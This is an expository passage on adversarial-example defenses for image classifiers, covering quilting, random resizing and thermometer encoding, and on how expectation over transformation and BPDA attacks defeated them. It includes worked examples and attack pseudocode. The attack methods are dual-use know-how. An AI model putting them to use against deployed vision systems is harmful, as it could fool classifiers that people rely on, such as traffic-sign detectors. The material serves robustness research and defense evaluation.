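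Retraining greatly improved every defense. Guo and colleagues report that quilting defended against 80 to 90 percent of the attacks, even at a strength of almost 0.08. This figure is apparently the share of correct labels that survived the attacks rather than ordinary accuracy, since the original network labels only 76 percent of clean images correctly. In a later test at a strength of 0.06, quilting with ResNet-50 had about 65 percent accuracy under attack, which is 86 percent of the original network's accuracy on clean images.

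In the retraining experiment and the one before it, the defender always took the nearest patch (K = 1), which makes quilting deterministic, so its success there is not evidence that randomness helps. In the later experiments, the defender chose at random from the ten nearest patches.

Guo and colleagues next combined the defenses and used other types of network. The combined prediction gave half the weight to quilting and split the other half among ten total-variation reconstructions, each with a new random selection of pixels. The strongest version also averaged over ten random crops. The next table shows accuracy under attacks made for the original ResNet-50, at a strength of 0.06.

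| Attack | Quilting, ResNet-50 | All three defenses, ResNet-50 | Quilting, Inception-v4 | All three defenses, Inception-v4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 72.1% | 73.0% | 75.1% |
| FGSM | 65.5% | 66.7% | 67.5% | 70.4% |
| Iterative FGSM | 65.6% | 67.0% | 69.3% | 71.5% |
| DeepFool | 65.2% | 67.1% | 68.7% | 71.5% |
| Carlini–Wagner L2 | 64.1% | 65.3% | 68.1% | 70.5% |

The best combination kept about 71 percent accuracy under every attack, less than 5 points below its accuracy on clean images. On ResNet-50, combining the defenses added only 1 or 2 points to quilting alone, although the two methods seemed to work in different ways. Switching to Inception-v4 helped at least as much, partly because that network is more accurate to begin with.

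These figures measure transfer, like those for Das and colleagues' JPEG ensemble. Guo and colleagues didn't report Inception-v4's accuracy on the same adversarial images without preprocessing, so the table doesn't separate the effect of the defenses from the effectiveness an attack ordinarily loses on a new network.

### New attacks on the retrained networks

In a harder, gray-box test, the attacker had access to the retrained networks but didn't know that images would be processed before classification. Guo and colleagues computed new adversarial images using each network's own gradients, then processed and classified them.

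Accuracy dropped sharply. With cropping, total-variation minimization or quilting, the network now labeled at most about 50 percent of adversarial images correctly. Bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression were weak defenses because they let through much of the effect of a large perturbation, so an image that fools the network before processing tends to fool it afterward.

Guo and colleagues took the result as a sign that randomness is "particularly crucial" for a strong defense. They may be right, but the random methods also change images in quite different ways from rounding and JPEG. A direct test would compare two versions of total-variation minimization, one that makes a new random selection of pixels each time and one that always uses the same selection.

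They also compared their methods with ensemble adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples made for several other networks. The model Tramèr and colleagues released was trained only on FGSM examples. The attack strength was again 0.06.

| Attack | Crops | Total-variation minimization | Quilting | Ensemble adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4% | 66.3% | 69.7% | 80.3% |
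| FGSM | 49.5% | 31.4% | 39.6% | 69.2% |
| Iterative FGSM | 43.9% | 41.0% | 33.2% | 5.1% |
| DeepFool | 44.9% | 44.7% | 34.5% | 1.8% |
| Carlini–Wagner L2 | 41.1% | 48.4% | 30.5% | 22.2% |

Adversarial training did best against FGSM, the attack used in training, and worst against the other three. Combining crops, total-variation minimization and quilting raised accuracy under DeepFool to 51.5 percent, compared with 1.8 percent for adversarial training.

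That contrast is misleading because the defenses faced different kinds of attacker. An adversarially trained network has no separate preprocessor, so an attack on the network is an attack on the whole defense. With crops, smoothing or quilting, the attacker saw the network but not the preprocessing. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this favored their methods, but add that their methods were also at a disadvantage because they assumed nothing about which attacks to expect.

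The top row shows accuracy on clean images. The original ResNet-50 labels 76 percent of them correctly. Cropping lowers that by about 11 points, total-variation minimization by about 10 and quilting by about 6. The last two figures are the losses that remain after retraining. *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection* (2018), which proposes a rival defense, calls this loss of clean accuracy the biggest obstacle for most defenses that transform the image.

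### The missing white-box test

Under Guo and colleagues' definition, a white-box attacker knows the defense. They also criticize other defenses for violating Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the adversary knows how it works. Yet they didn't test their own defenses against such an attacker. In each experiment they called "white-box", the attacker computed the perturbation for a network that received unprocessed images.

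In one version of their abstract, Guo and colleagues report that their best defense eliminates 60 percent of strong "white-box" attacks. The version on the website of ICLR 2018, the conference that published the paper, has "gray-box" instead, which fits the experiments.

The released code confirms that the "whitebox" option attacks the retrained network without running the preprocessor. The function for the Carlini–Wagner attack is slightly adaptive. By default, it randomly drops pixels during the search and penalizes perturbations with high total variation, although the paper mentions neither. But it never runs the total-variation reconstruction or the quilting, so the attacker doesn't learn how either one changes the perturbation.

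The case for non-differentiable, random preprocessing therefore depended on the expectation that an attack that took it into account would be difficult. Guo and colleagues left designing such attacks to future work. In 2018, other researchers built them and reduced the accuracy of classifiers defended by either total-variation minimization or quilting to 0 percent.

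## Randomized resizing and the attack that averages over it

Guo and colleagues' favored defenses were both random and hard to differentiate through, so their results don't show which property mattered. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) relied on randomness alone. Its preprocessor resizes the image slightly and pads it with zeros, and an attacker can backpropagate through both operations. The attacker's only obstacle is not knowing which size and position the defender will draw.

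### 12,528 ways to place an image

The defender starts with a 299×299 image, picks a random size r from 299 to 330 pixels, and resizes the image to r×r. The defender then places the resized image at a random position in a 331×331 square and fills the rest with zeros. An ordinary ImageNet network classifies the padded image without retraining.

An image of size r leaves 331 − r spare pixels in each direction. The left border can therefore have any width from 0 to 331 − r, which gives 332 − r choices. The top border has as many, so there are (332 − r)² positions. At size 299 that is 33² = 1,089, and at size 330 it is 2² = 4. The total is

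33² + 32² + … + 2² = (33 · 34 · 67)/6 − 1 = 12,528

These patterns are not equally likely. If the defender picks a size and then a position, each uniformly at random, each pattern at size 330 has a 1 in 128 chance of being drawn, and each pattern at size 299 has a 1 in 34,848 chance.

Xie and colleagues expected random resizing to work best against iterative attacks, whose closely fitted perturbations are easier to disrupt than FGSM's. They therefore suggested combining it with ensemble adversarial training, which does well against FGSM. They kept the range of sizes narrow because a wider one would have reduced accuracy on clean images too much.

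### Tests with fixed patterns

Xie and colleagues tested four networks on 5,000 ImageNet images that all four classified correctly, so accuracy without an attack or a defense was 100 percent. Random resizing and padding lowered it to between 97.3 and 99.3 percent. They then considered three kinds of attacker:

- In the "vanilla" attack, the attacker targets the bare network and ignores the preprocessing.
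- In the single-pattern attack, the attacker includes one fixed pattern, with the image at its original size in the center of the square.
- In the ensemble-pattern attack, the attacker tries to fool 21 fixed patterns at once. Twenty of them combine four sizes (299, 307, 315 and 323) with five positions (the corners and the center), and the last is an image enlarged to fill the whole square.

The table gives the accuracy of Inception-v3. FGSM budgets are in levels out of 255, and the last column comes from 500 of the images.

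| Attack | Bare network | Randomized, vanilla attack | Randomized, single-pattern attack | Randomized, ensemble-pattern attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 2 levels | 33.2% | 65.1% | 63.8% | 41.2% |
| FGSM, 5 levels | 31.1% | 54.5% | 53.9% | 34.0% |
| FGSM, 10 levels | 33.0% | 52.4% | 51.8% | 32.8% |
| DeepFool | 0% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% |
| Carlini–Wagner L2 | 0% | 96.9% | 97.4% | 62.9% |

Once the attacker prepared for 21 patterns, random resizing gave Inception-v3 practically no protection against FGSM at a budget of 10 levels. Its lowest accuracy was 32.8 percent, compared with 33.0 percent without the defense. ResNet-v2-101 fell further, to 21.7 percent, compared with 20.4 percent without the defense.

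The much higher figures for DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner are weaker evidence, because both attacks look for minimal perturbations. Xie and colleagues didn't test a multi-step attack that uses a fixed budget in full, such as iterative FGSM or PGD. The network with ensemble adversarial training did best, with 86.1 to 93.5 percent under the ensemble-pattern attacks.

Two further experiments used much less randomness. In one, Xie and colleagues enlarged every image to 330×330 pixels, which left only four possible positions for it in the 331×331 square. The attacker prepared for three of them and the defender used the fourth. In the other, the defender enlarged the image from 330 to 331 pixels after the attack.

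| Attack on Inception-v3 | Accuracy on the three prepared positions | Accuracy on the fourth position | Accuracy before resizing by one pixel | Accuracy after resizing by one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 10 levels | 34.5% | 38.8% | 36.4% | 51.0% |
| DeepFool | 0.9% | 97.2% | 2.6% | 99.4% |
| Carlini–Wagner L2 | 0.8% | 70.2% | 2.6% | 97.8% |

A one-pixel shift undid nearly all the DeepFool examples, which Xie and colleagues took as evidence for the defense. But the defender always used the one position the attacker had left out, and an attacker who knew about all four could have included it. The experiment shows how closely these perturbations fit the positions they were made for, but not that it is hard to find a perturbation that works at all four.

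Xie and colleagues acknowledged that the strongest attacker would consider every possible pattern. They dismissed this as "computationally impossible", because attacking all 12,528 patterns at once would take extremely long and might not converge.

### Second place at NIPS 2017

The defense also did well in a contest that Google Brain organized for the NIPS 2017 machine-learning conference. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the rules. Teams submitted programs, and the organizers ran 156 attacks against 107 defenses on 5,000 secret images. For each batch of images, they drew a budget of 4, 8, 12 or 16 levels out of 255. A defense's score was the share of adversarial images it labeled correctly.

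Xie's team entered the network trained with ensemble adversarial training and used a narrower range of sizes, from 310 to 330. The entry also flipped images at random and averaged the predictions over 30 random patterns. It scored 0.924 and came second, while the same network without the randomization scored 0.773 and came 56th.

The attackers did not know about the random resizing, so the contest measured black-box robustness. Even so, the entry did much worse than its average against the most effective attack, labeling only 25.2 percent of images correctly. That was still far better than the 1.9 percent of the network without randomization, and better than the winning defense's 11.8 percent. The entry in 24th place had the highest worst-case score, 53.6 percent. Kurakin and colleagues concluded that a model can be accurate against most attacks and still be vulnerable to an adversary who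 finds the right one.

### Stop signs, a cat and a turtle

By then, other researchers had published a way to attack a wide range of transformations at once. The method came out of a July 2017 dispute about self-driving cars.

Lu, Sibai, Fabry and Forsyth argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that a moving camera makes adversarial stop signs harmless. A car photographs a sign from many distances as it approaches, and a perturbation might work from only a few of them. The car could then take a majority vote over the frames. To test this, they perturbed photographs of stop signs by up to 51 levels out of 255, printed them on office paper, and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 meters.

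For the iterative attack on YOLO, a network that finds and labels objects in a scene, the destruction rate rose from 32 percent at the shorter distance to 86 percent at the longer one. In another test, a car was driven toward printed signs mounted on a real sign, and YOLO rarely mislabeled them. In one run it labeled a perturbed sign as a sports ball in two frames and identified it correctly in all the others.

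The evidence was weaker than the title suggests. At 1.5 meters YOLO found only 28 percent of the unaltered printed signs, which makes an attack's effect hard to measure. Greater distance didn't always weaken the attack either. For FGSM examples made for a traffic-sign classifier, the destruction rate fell from 70 percent at 0.5 meters to 22 percent at 1.5 meters. Lu and his coauthors concluded that a perturbation works best at one distance. But they had built each perturbation for a single view, and they asked whether someone could make one that worked for most views.

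Within about a week, Athalye (2017) responded in *Robust adversarial inputs*, a post on OpenAI's website. The post confirmed that ordinary adversarial examples are fragile. Enlarging an adversarial photograph of a cat by a factor of 1.002 restored the label "tabby cat". Xie and colleagues later found the same fragility when they enlarged images by one pixel in 330. But Athalye also produced a cat image that fooled the classifier at every zoom level in a chosen range, by optimizing it over many randomly rescaled copies.

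Athalye and Sutskever (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, named the method expectation over transformation (EOT) and compared it with two simpler attacks. The goal of all three attacks was to make Inception-v3 label the cat an "oil filter" at every zoom from 1× to 5× while changing each pixel value by at most 0.05.

| Attack | Zoom levels at which the image fooled the classifier |
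|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 1× only |
| PGD on five fixed zoom levels | 1×, 2×, 3×, 4× and 5×, but not other levels in the range |
| EOT, with random zoom levels | The whole range |

The attack on five fixed zoom levels failed because the perturbation fitted those levels and did not carry over to the ones in between. Xie and colleagues' attack on 21 fixed patterns failed in the same way a few months later.

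An expanded version of the paper, by Athalye, Engstrom, Ilyas and Kwok, extended EOT to solid objects. Here the random transformation simulates a photograph of the object from a random angle and distance, with random lighting, background, noise and errors in the printed colors. The attacker changes only the object's texture, meaning the colors on its surface. In simulation, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label to an average of 83.4 percent of views across 200 objects. For flat images under random rotation, scaling, shifting, noise and brightness, the average was 96.4 percent.

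They then made two of the objects on a color 3D printer and took 100 photographs of each.

| Printed object | Labeled as the attacker's target | Labeled as another wrong class | Labeled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle (target: "rifle") | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball (target: "espresso") | 59% | 31% | 10% |

When the classifier didn't label the turtle a rifle, it often chose something similar, such as "revolver" or "holster". In its announcement, *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (2017), the researchers' group labsix described the turtle as classified as a rifle "at every viewpoint", a stronger claim than the paper's count supports.

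Three of the four researchers who had made the original claim also changed their position that year. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) marked the outline of a stop sign in frames from 12 videos and mapped each frame's gradient back onto the sign. They averaged the gradients, changed the sign's pattern by a small step, and repeated the process hundreds or thousands of times. The resulting patterns reliably fooled the Faster R-CNN detector when inserted into new videos. When printed as signs, two of the three patterns worked only occasionally. The third worked better, but it was much more extreme and anyone would notice it. Perturbations that work from many viewpoints therefore exist, but working from more viewpoints takes a larger change, as Athalye and his coauthors also report.

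### Optimizing the average

An ordinary targeted attack minimizes the loss J(x′, y*) for the class y* that the attacker wants. EOT minimizes the average loss over the transformations the defender might draw:

minimize over x′:  L(x′) = Σₜ p(t) · J(t(x′), y*),  subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

Here t is one transformation and p(t) is the probability of drawing it. For random resizing, the sum has 12,528 terms. Because J is the negative logarithm of a probability, minimizing the sum is the same as maximizing the average log-probability of the class y*. An untargeted attack instead uses the true class and maximizes the sum.

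The gradient follows from two facts. The derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, and the probabilities p(t) don't depend on the image. Therefore

∇L(x′) = Σₜ p(t) · ∇J(t(x′), y*)

The gradient of the average loss is the average of the gradients for the individual transformations. Backpropagation can compute each of these gradients because its transformation is known and fixed. If the transformations form a continuous range, an integral replaces the sum, and the same result holds under mild conditions. The attacker has to average the gradients rather than the transformed images, because averaging many shifted images produces a blurred image that the classifier never receives.

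The two-pixel classifier from the earlier blurring example illustrates the effect of averaging. It outputs "cat" when the score 3a − b is above 0.9, and the attacker may again change each pixel by 0.06. The defender flips the image with probability ½, which swaps the pixels and changes the score to 3b − a. The gradient of the score is (3, −1) without the flip and (−1, 3) with it, so the average gradient is (1, 1).

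| Gradient the attacker uses | a | b | Score, not flipped | Score, flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean image) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Not flipped only | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 1.24 |
| Flipped only | 0.56 | 0.44 | 1.24 | 0.76 |
| Average of both | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

An attacker who uses the gradient from one draw lowers the score for that draw but raises it for the other, so the classifier still outputs "cat" half the time. The two gradients have opposite signs at both pixels, but the positive entry in each is larger in magnitude. Their average is therefore positive at both pixels, so the attacker darkens both. The resulting image fools the classifier whether or not the defender flips it.

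### Estimating the average from a few draws

The attacker doesn't have to compute the whole sum. At each step, the attacker draws m transformations t₁, …, tₘ in the same way as the defender does and uses

ĝ = (1/m) · Σⱼ ∇J(tⱼ(x′), y*)

On average, this estimate equals the true gradient. If one entry of the gradient has standard deviation σ across draws, its average over m draws has standard error σ/√m, so quadrupling the number of draws halves the standard error.

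Attacks such as PGD use only the sign of each gradient entry. Suppose an entry's true average is 0.1 and its values across draws follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

| Draws per step (m) | Standard error | Chance of the right sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 54% |
| 30 | 0.18 | 71% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 84% |
| 400 | 0.05 | 98% |

Even the first row is useful to an attacker. A 299×299 color image has 268,203 pixel values, so at 54 percent the right signs would outnumber the wrong ones by about 21,000 on average, and this small advantage accumulates over many steps. The complete attack is short:

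```
x′ ← x
repeat for each step:
    g ← 0
    repeat m times:
        draw a random transformation t
        g ← g + (1/m) · gradient of J(t(x′), y*) with respect to x′
    x′ ← x′ − α · sign(g)
    clip x′ to within ε of x and to the legal pixel range
return x′
```

Sangxia Huang, who came second in both attack tracks at NIPS 2017, used much the same procedure in the untargeted track, averaging gradients over several networks and a few random perspective changes. In the competition report, Huang calls the idea natural but knew of no earlier description of it. Huang dropped the random changes for targeted attacks because they greatly reduced the success rate even against known networks.

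How many draws are enough depends on the defense. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019), whose defense randomizes the path an image takes through the network, reports no significant gain from more than 10 draws per step. In the tests in *DRIFT* (2025), on another random defense, going from 5 to 20 draws lowered robust accuracy by 5.8 points at a budget of 1/255 and by about 19 points at 4/255 and 8/255. At 8/255, 6.3 of those points came from the increase from 10 to 20 draws. A test that stops at 10 draws can therefore overstate a random defense's robustness, and it is safer to keep adding draws until accuracy stops falling.

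### The result on random resizing

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, applied EOT to random resizing as part of a wider study of ICLR 2018 defenses. They attacked Inception-v3 on 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet images, each with a random target class. The attacker knew how the defender randomly chose the size and position, but not the values chosen.

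Because the defense is random, an adversarial image might fool the classifier on one attempt and fail on the next. Athalye and colleagues therefore counted an attack as successful only if the classifier got the image wrong ten times out of ten. An image that worked on 90 percent of attempts would pass this test only about a third of the time. The attack still reached its target class on 100 percent of images and reduced accuracy to 0.0 percent.

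| Attack on randomized Inception-v3 | Budget per pixel value | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM on 21 fixed patterns (Xie and colleagues) | 10/255 | 32.8% |
| EOT (Athalye and colleagues) | 0.031, about 8/255 | 0.0% |

The attack had a smaller budget than the one that had left 32.8 percent, and it had to produce a chosen class, which is harder than causing any error. Averaging the predictions over 30 patterns, as the competition entry did, would help little here because nearly every pattern gives the wrong label.

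Athalye and colleagues did not attack the competition entry, which also used ensemble adversarial training. That training is unlikely to have protected the entry, though, because without the randomization the same network kept only 0.2 percent accuracy under DeepFool and 0.9 percent under Carlini–Wagner in Xie and colleagues' tests.

### Why the attacker can skip most of the patterns

Xie and colleagues estimated the computation an attack would need by assuming that the attacker would have to process all 12,528 patterns at once. Each step would then take 12,528 gradients, and 1,000 steps would take about 12.5 million. The attack by Athalye and colleagues used 30 draws per step for 1,000 steps, or 30,000 gradients per image, according to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* by Gao, Shumailov and colleagues.

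A random sample of patterns can replace the full list because its error, σ/√m, depends on how much the gradients vary (σ) and the number of draws (m), not on the number of patterns. Similarly, an opinion poll of 1,000 randomly chosen people is almost as precise for a whole country as for a large city.

Sampling new patterns at every step also prevents the overfitting that undermined the ensemble-pattern attack. A perturbation with 268,203 adjustable values can easily satisfy 21 fixed conditions in a way that depends on exactly where each pixel lands. If the patterns change at every step, adjustments that help with only one pattern soon stop helping, while those that help with many add up and tend to work on patterns the attacker never sampled.

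Gao and colleagues showed in 2022 that an attack needs little sampling to break this defense. They repeated the attack in its untargeted form with a single fresh draw at each step. After 200 gradient steps, it succeeded on 100 percent of images, although it had sampled at most 1.6 percent of the patterns. Similarly, against a defense that rotates images by a random angle of up to 90 degrees in either direction, 50 steps with one draw each worked as well as 10 steps with five draws each.

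Their explanation is that an iterative attack already averages over its own steps, so long as the steps are small and numerous. This fails in the two-pixel example, where the sign of a single draw's gradient is always (+, −) or (−, +). Sign steps based on one draw therefore only move the image back and forth and never darken both pixels, while steps proportional to the gradient itself would eventually darken both. Gao and colleagues found that averaging several draws per step helps when a defense is random enough, and they still recommend it for strong tests.

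EOT can fail if the budget is too small or the transformations are too extreme. For example, replacing every pixel with a random value would remove any perturbation, but it would also destroy the image. Random resizing is far less extreme, because Xie and colleagues limited the size change to about 10 percent to protect clean accuracy. Later designers tried to make attacks harder by combining many more kinds of random transformation.

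## Approximate gradients through quantization, compression and total-variation minimization

Averaging gradients defeated random resizing because an attacker can backpropagate through each resize. Averaging doesn't work against rounding, JPEG compression or image quilting, which give no useful gradient. In the same 2018 study, Athalye and colleagues bypassed these defenses by using an approximate gradient. They also explained how a defense can stop gradient-based attacks and still be vulnerable.

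### Why rounding hides adversarial examples

Rounding to 4 bits turns every whole-number pixel value from 94 to 110 into 102. The derivative of the rounding function is zero within each such range and undefined at the jumps between ranges, such as the one at 93.5.

The chain rule multiplies the classifier's gradient by the preprocessor's derivatives. If those derivatives are all zero, the product is zero too. PGD moves each pixel value according to the sign of its gradient entry, and the sign of zero is zero, so the attack never leaves its starting point. A researcher who counts these failures as robustness will conclude that the defense works almost perfectly, even if the classifier is still vulnerable.

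An adversarial example is an image within the budget that the system f(g(x)) labels wrongly. Whether one exists depends on the labels, and the gradient only affects how easy it is to find. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) likewise argue in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that a model is safe only if no image within the budget is adversarial, and that breaking the gradients does not guarantee this.

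Researchers already used the term "gradient masking" for any model without useful gradients. Athalye and colleagues introduced "obfuscated gradients" for defenses whose design necessarily has this effect, and described three forms:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because of an operation such as rounding or because of numerical instability.
- Stochastic gradients change with the defense's random choices.
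- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from defenses that run an image through a long loop of network computations. The chain rule then multiplies so many factors that the result shrinks toward zero or grows enormously.

### Running the preprocessor forward and skipping it backward

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) handles shattered gradients. As with blurring, the exact gradient is Gᵀ ∇_z J(z, y), where z is the processed image and G is the matrix of the preprocessor's derivatives.

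A preprocessor has to keep the picture recognizable, so its output usually resembles its input: g(x) ≈ x. If the two were exactly equal, G would be the identity matrix, which leaves any gradient unchanged. The attacker therefore uses the identity in place of G:

∇ₓJ(g(x), y) ≈ ∇_z J(z, y),  where z = g(x)

The attacker runs the image through the real preprocessor and the classifier, backpropagates only as far as the processed image, and uses that gradient to update the unprocessed image.

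Rounding and the identity have similar values but very different slopes at individual points. Their average slopes over a whole step of the staircase agree, however, because raising a pixel value by 17 also raises the rounded value by 17. An attacker who keeps moving in one direction will eventually reach the next jump. Athalye and colleagues found such gradients good enough when averaged over many iterations, although BPDA often needs more iterations than an attack with exact gradients.

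Suppose a classifier computes the score 3a − b from two pixels, a and b, and outputs "cat" if the score is above 145. The defender first rounds both pixels to 4 bits. In the clean image, a = 100 and b = 105. Both round to 102, so the score is 204 and the classifier outputs "cat". The attacker may change each pixel by up to 8 levels before rounding.

The true gradient of the defended system is (0, 0), so PGD stays at the clean image. If the attacker treats rounding as the identity, the gradient is (3, −1). To lower the score, the attacker decreases a and increases b, here by 2 levels per step.

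| Step | a | b | a, rounded | b, rounded | Score with rounding | Score without rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 105 | 102 | 102 | 204 | 195 |
| 1 | 98 | 107 | 102 | 102 | 204 | 187 |
| 2 | 96 | 109 | 102 | 102 | 204 | 179 |
| 3 | 94 | 111 | 102 | 119 | 187 | 171 |
| 4 | 92 | 113 | 85 | 119 | 136 | 163 |

The first two steps have no visible effect. Then b crosses a midpoint, and one step later a does too. The score falls to 136, and the system no longer outputs "cat". The perturbation is just within the budget.

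### Keeping the real preprocessor in the forward pass

The last column of the table shows the score an attacker would compute without the rounding. After four steps that score is still 163, so this attacker would conclude that the attack had failed, although the image already fools the real system. The attacker could also make the opposite mistake and stop at an image that fools the bare classifier but is classified correctly after rounding.

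A further reason to keep the real preprocessor in the forward pass is that a neural network's gradient, unlike a linear classifier's, depends on the image it receives, and the defended network receives only processed images. If the attacker uses the identity in both passes, the preprocessor drops out of the calculation, leaving an ordinary static attack.

Athalye and colleagues tried using a substitute for the defense in both the forward and backward passes. This attack failed completely against PixelDefend, which cleans images with a generative model (a network that has learned what typical images look like). Against thermometer encoding, a defense related to rounding, it was many times less effective than BPDA. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of the same error: Das and colleagues' test of JPEG, in which the attack left out the compression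 step.

The identity is only a special case. If the preprocessor's output doesn't resemble its input, the attacker can choose any differentiable function h that approximates g, run g forward, and use the derivatives of h backward:

∇ₓJ(g(x), y) ≈ Hᵀ ∇_z J(z, y),  where z = g(x)

Here H is the matrix of derivatives of h at x. The same substitution works for a troublesome layer anywhere in a network. Shin and Song's cubic curve could serve as h for the rounding step in JPEG. They used it in both the forward and backward passes, which worked well, probably because the curve closely approximates true rounding.

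The attacker can also train a network to approximate the preprocessing in the backward pass. *Keep It Real* (2025) uses two versions of BPDA to test defenses that compress images with neural networks. One version uses the identity in the backward pass, and the other uses a U-Net (an image-to-image network) trained to imitate the compressor's output.

### Attacks on Guo and colleagues' transformations

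Guo and colleagues had proposed or tested five transformations. Each needed BPDA, expectation over transformation (EOT) or both.

| Transformation | Differentiable? | Random? | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping and rescaling | Yes | Yes | EOT |
| Bit-depth reduction | No | No | BPDA with the identity |
| JPEG compression | No | No | BPDA with the identity |
| Total-variation minimization | No | Yes | EOT and BPDA |
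| Image quilting | No | Yes | EOT and BPDA |

The two methods combine easily. At each step, the attacker runs the random preprocessor m times on the current image x′, which gives m processed images z₁, …, zₘ. With the identity as the substitute, the gradient estimate is

ĝ = (1/m) · Σⱼ ∇_z J(zⱼ, y*)

where y* is the class the attacker wants. The attacker runs the total-variation solver or the quilting program but never differentiates through it.

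This weakens the argument for total-variation minimization and quilting. Guo and colleagues had pointed out that total-variation minimization solves a complex optimization problem, and that the graph cuts in quilting make differentiable approximations harder to use. Both features make an accurate gradient harder to get, but attacks succeeded with a rough one.

A rough gradient works for total-variation minimization because changes that the smoothing removes have no effect, while those that survive it accumulate. In the earlier 16-pixel example, raising one of the four kept pixels on the left by 1 raised the whole left side by ¼. The identity approximation is wrong for such a single-pixel change, but it is right for a change that raises the whole side.

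Quilting chooses the database patch closest to the incoming one. If the attacker moves a patch by δ, the squared distance to another patch q falls by 2δ·(q − p) relative to the squared distance to the current choice p. The output still changes in jumps, as with rounding, but the move favors replacement patches that differ from p in the direction of δ, so the jumps tend to help the attacker.

Athalye and colleagues first reproduced the earlier results on an Inception-v3 classifier. At a normalized L2 strength of 0.01, the strongest defenses kept more than 60 percent accuracy against attacks that ignored the preprocessing. The new attack, at the same strength, reduced the strongest defense's accuracy to 0 percent and made the classifier output the attacker's randomly chosen target label every time.

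This was the smallest budget Guo and colleagues had considered, one-sixth of the strength they used in most comparisons. The study's text also gives it as a root-mean-square change of 0.05 on a 0-to-1 scale, but its summary table gives 0.005, which is probably right. For an image whose pixel values have a root mean square of about 0.5, a strength of 0.01 is a change of 0.005, or roughly 1.3 levels out of 255.

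The attack did not cover all of Guo and colleagues' experiments. It targeted a standard classifier, whereas the best earlier results came from networks retrained on processed images. Retraining doesn't hide gradients, however, so there is little reason to think it would have stopped the attack. Athalye and colleagues also didn't test combinations of transformations, relying instead on He and colleagues' finding that combining weak defenses adds little.

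After corresponding with Guo and colleagues, they conceded in a footnote that the defense may be stronger if the attacker doesn't know exactly how the quilting works. For example, a defender could keep the patch database secret. An attacker could build a similar database from public photographs, but neither paper tests whether an attack prepared on one database works on another.

BPDA with EOT has since become a routine test for defenses that clean images. *TARO* (2026) uses 50 steps with 15 draws each, or 750 runs of the defense per image. The strongest setting in *PurSAMERE* (2026) uses 200 steps with 20 draws each, or 4,000 runs.

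### Thermometer encoding

Rounding makes each pixel value less precise. *Thermometer Encoding* (Buckman, Roy and colleagues, 2018) replaces the value with a list of zeros and ones. For a pixel value x between 0 and 1 and l levels, the k-th entry is 1 if x is greater than k/l, and 0 otherwise. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, like mercury six-tenths of the way up a thermometer.

Thermometer encoding builds on Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation that networks are vulnerable because they respond almost linearly to their inputs. It replaces each pixel value with a list, and the network has a separate weight for each entry, so the network's response to a pixel can be nonlinear. The encoding therefore does more than erase small changes, but its jumps shatter the gradient just as rounding does.

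Buckman and colleagues knew that ordinary gradient attacks would not work, so they built an attack for the encoded lists called logit-space projected gradient ascent (LS-PGA). Under this attack, a CIFAR-10 classifier with thermometer encoding kept 50 percent accuracy at a budget of 0.031, about 8/255. Adversarial training with seven steps of LS-PGA raised that to about 80 percent. They reported a new record for robustness to white-box attacks, up from 50.00 to 79.16 percent.

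The identity cannot stand in for this preprocessor, because it turns one number into ten. For the backward pass, Athalye and colleagues used

h(x)ₖ = min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1)

For x = 0.66, the first six entries are 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16 and 0.06, and the other four are 0. Rounding each entry up to a whole number gives the thermometer code. (The paper prints "floor", which would round all ten down to 0.) The slope is 1 for the first six entries and 0 for the others, so some of the classifier's gradient reaches the pixel.

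| CIFAR-10 classifier, budget 0.031 | Accuracy under LS-PGA | Accuracy under BPDA |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding and adversarial training | 80% | 30% |

Without adversarial training, the encoded network's accuracy fell to 1 percent at half the budget, no measurable improvement over a standard network. With adversarial training, it reached the 30 percent in the second row, below the 47 percent that ordinary adversarial training achieved without encoding. The encoded network had trained against LS-PGA, a fairly weak attack, and had not learned to withstand a stronger one.

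The original evaluation already contained a clue, because an attacker with no access to the defended network did better than one with full access. Adversarial examples made for a different network, which was adversarially trained but lacked the encoding, reduced accuracy to 67 percent, compared with 80 percent under the full-access attack.

### Five warning signs

That reversal is one of five signs of obfuscated gradients that Athalye and colleagues list. Each is a result that shouldn't occur if the attack is working properly.

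- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones. An iterative attack can take the same step and then improve on it, so if it does worse, it has probably become stuck.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones. A white-box attacker has all the information a black-box attacker has, and more.
- Attacks with an unlimited budget sometimes fail. With no limit, the attacker could replace the image with a picture of something else, so every classifier should fail.
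- Random search finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks don't. Trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget is a crude method, and a useful gradient should beat it.
- A larger budget doesn't increase the success rate. Every perturbation allowed under a small budget is also allowed under a large one.

The two-pixel system with rounding shows the last three. An attack that uses the system's true gradient fails at every budget, even an unlimited one. But 6 of the 289 whole-number images within 8 levels of the clean one fool the system, so random guessing would find one after about 50 tries.

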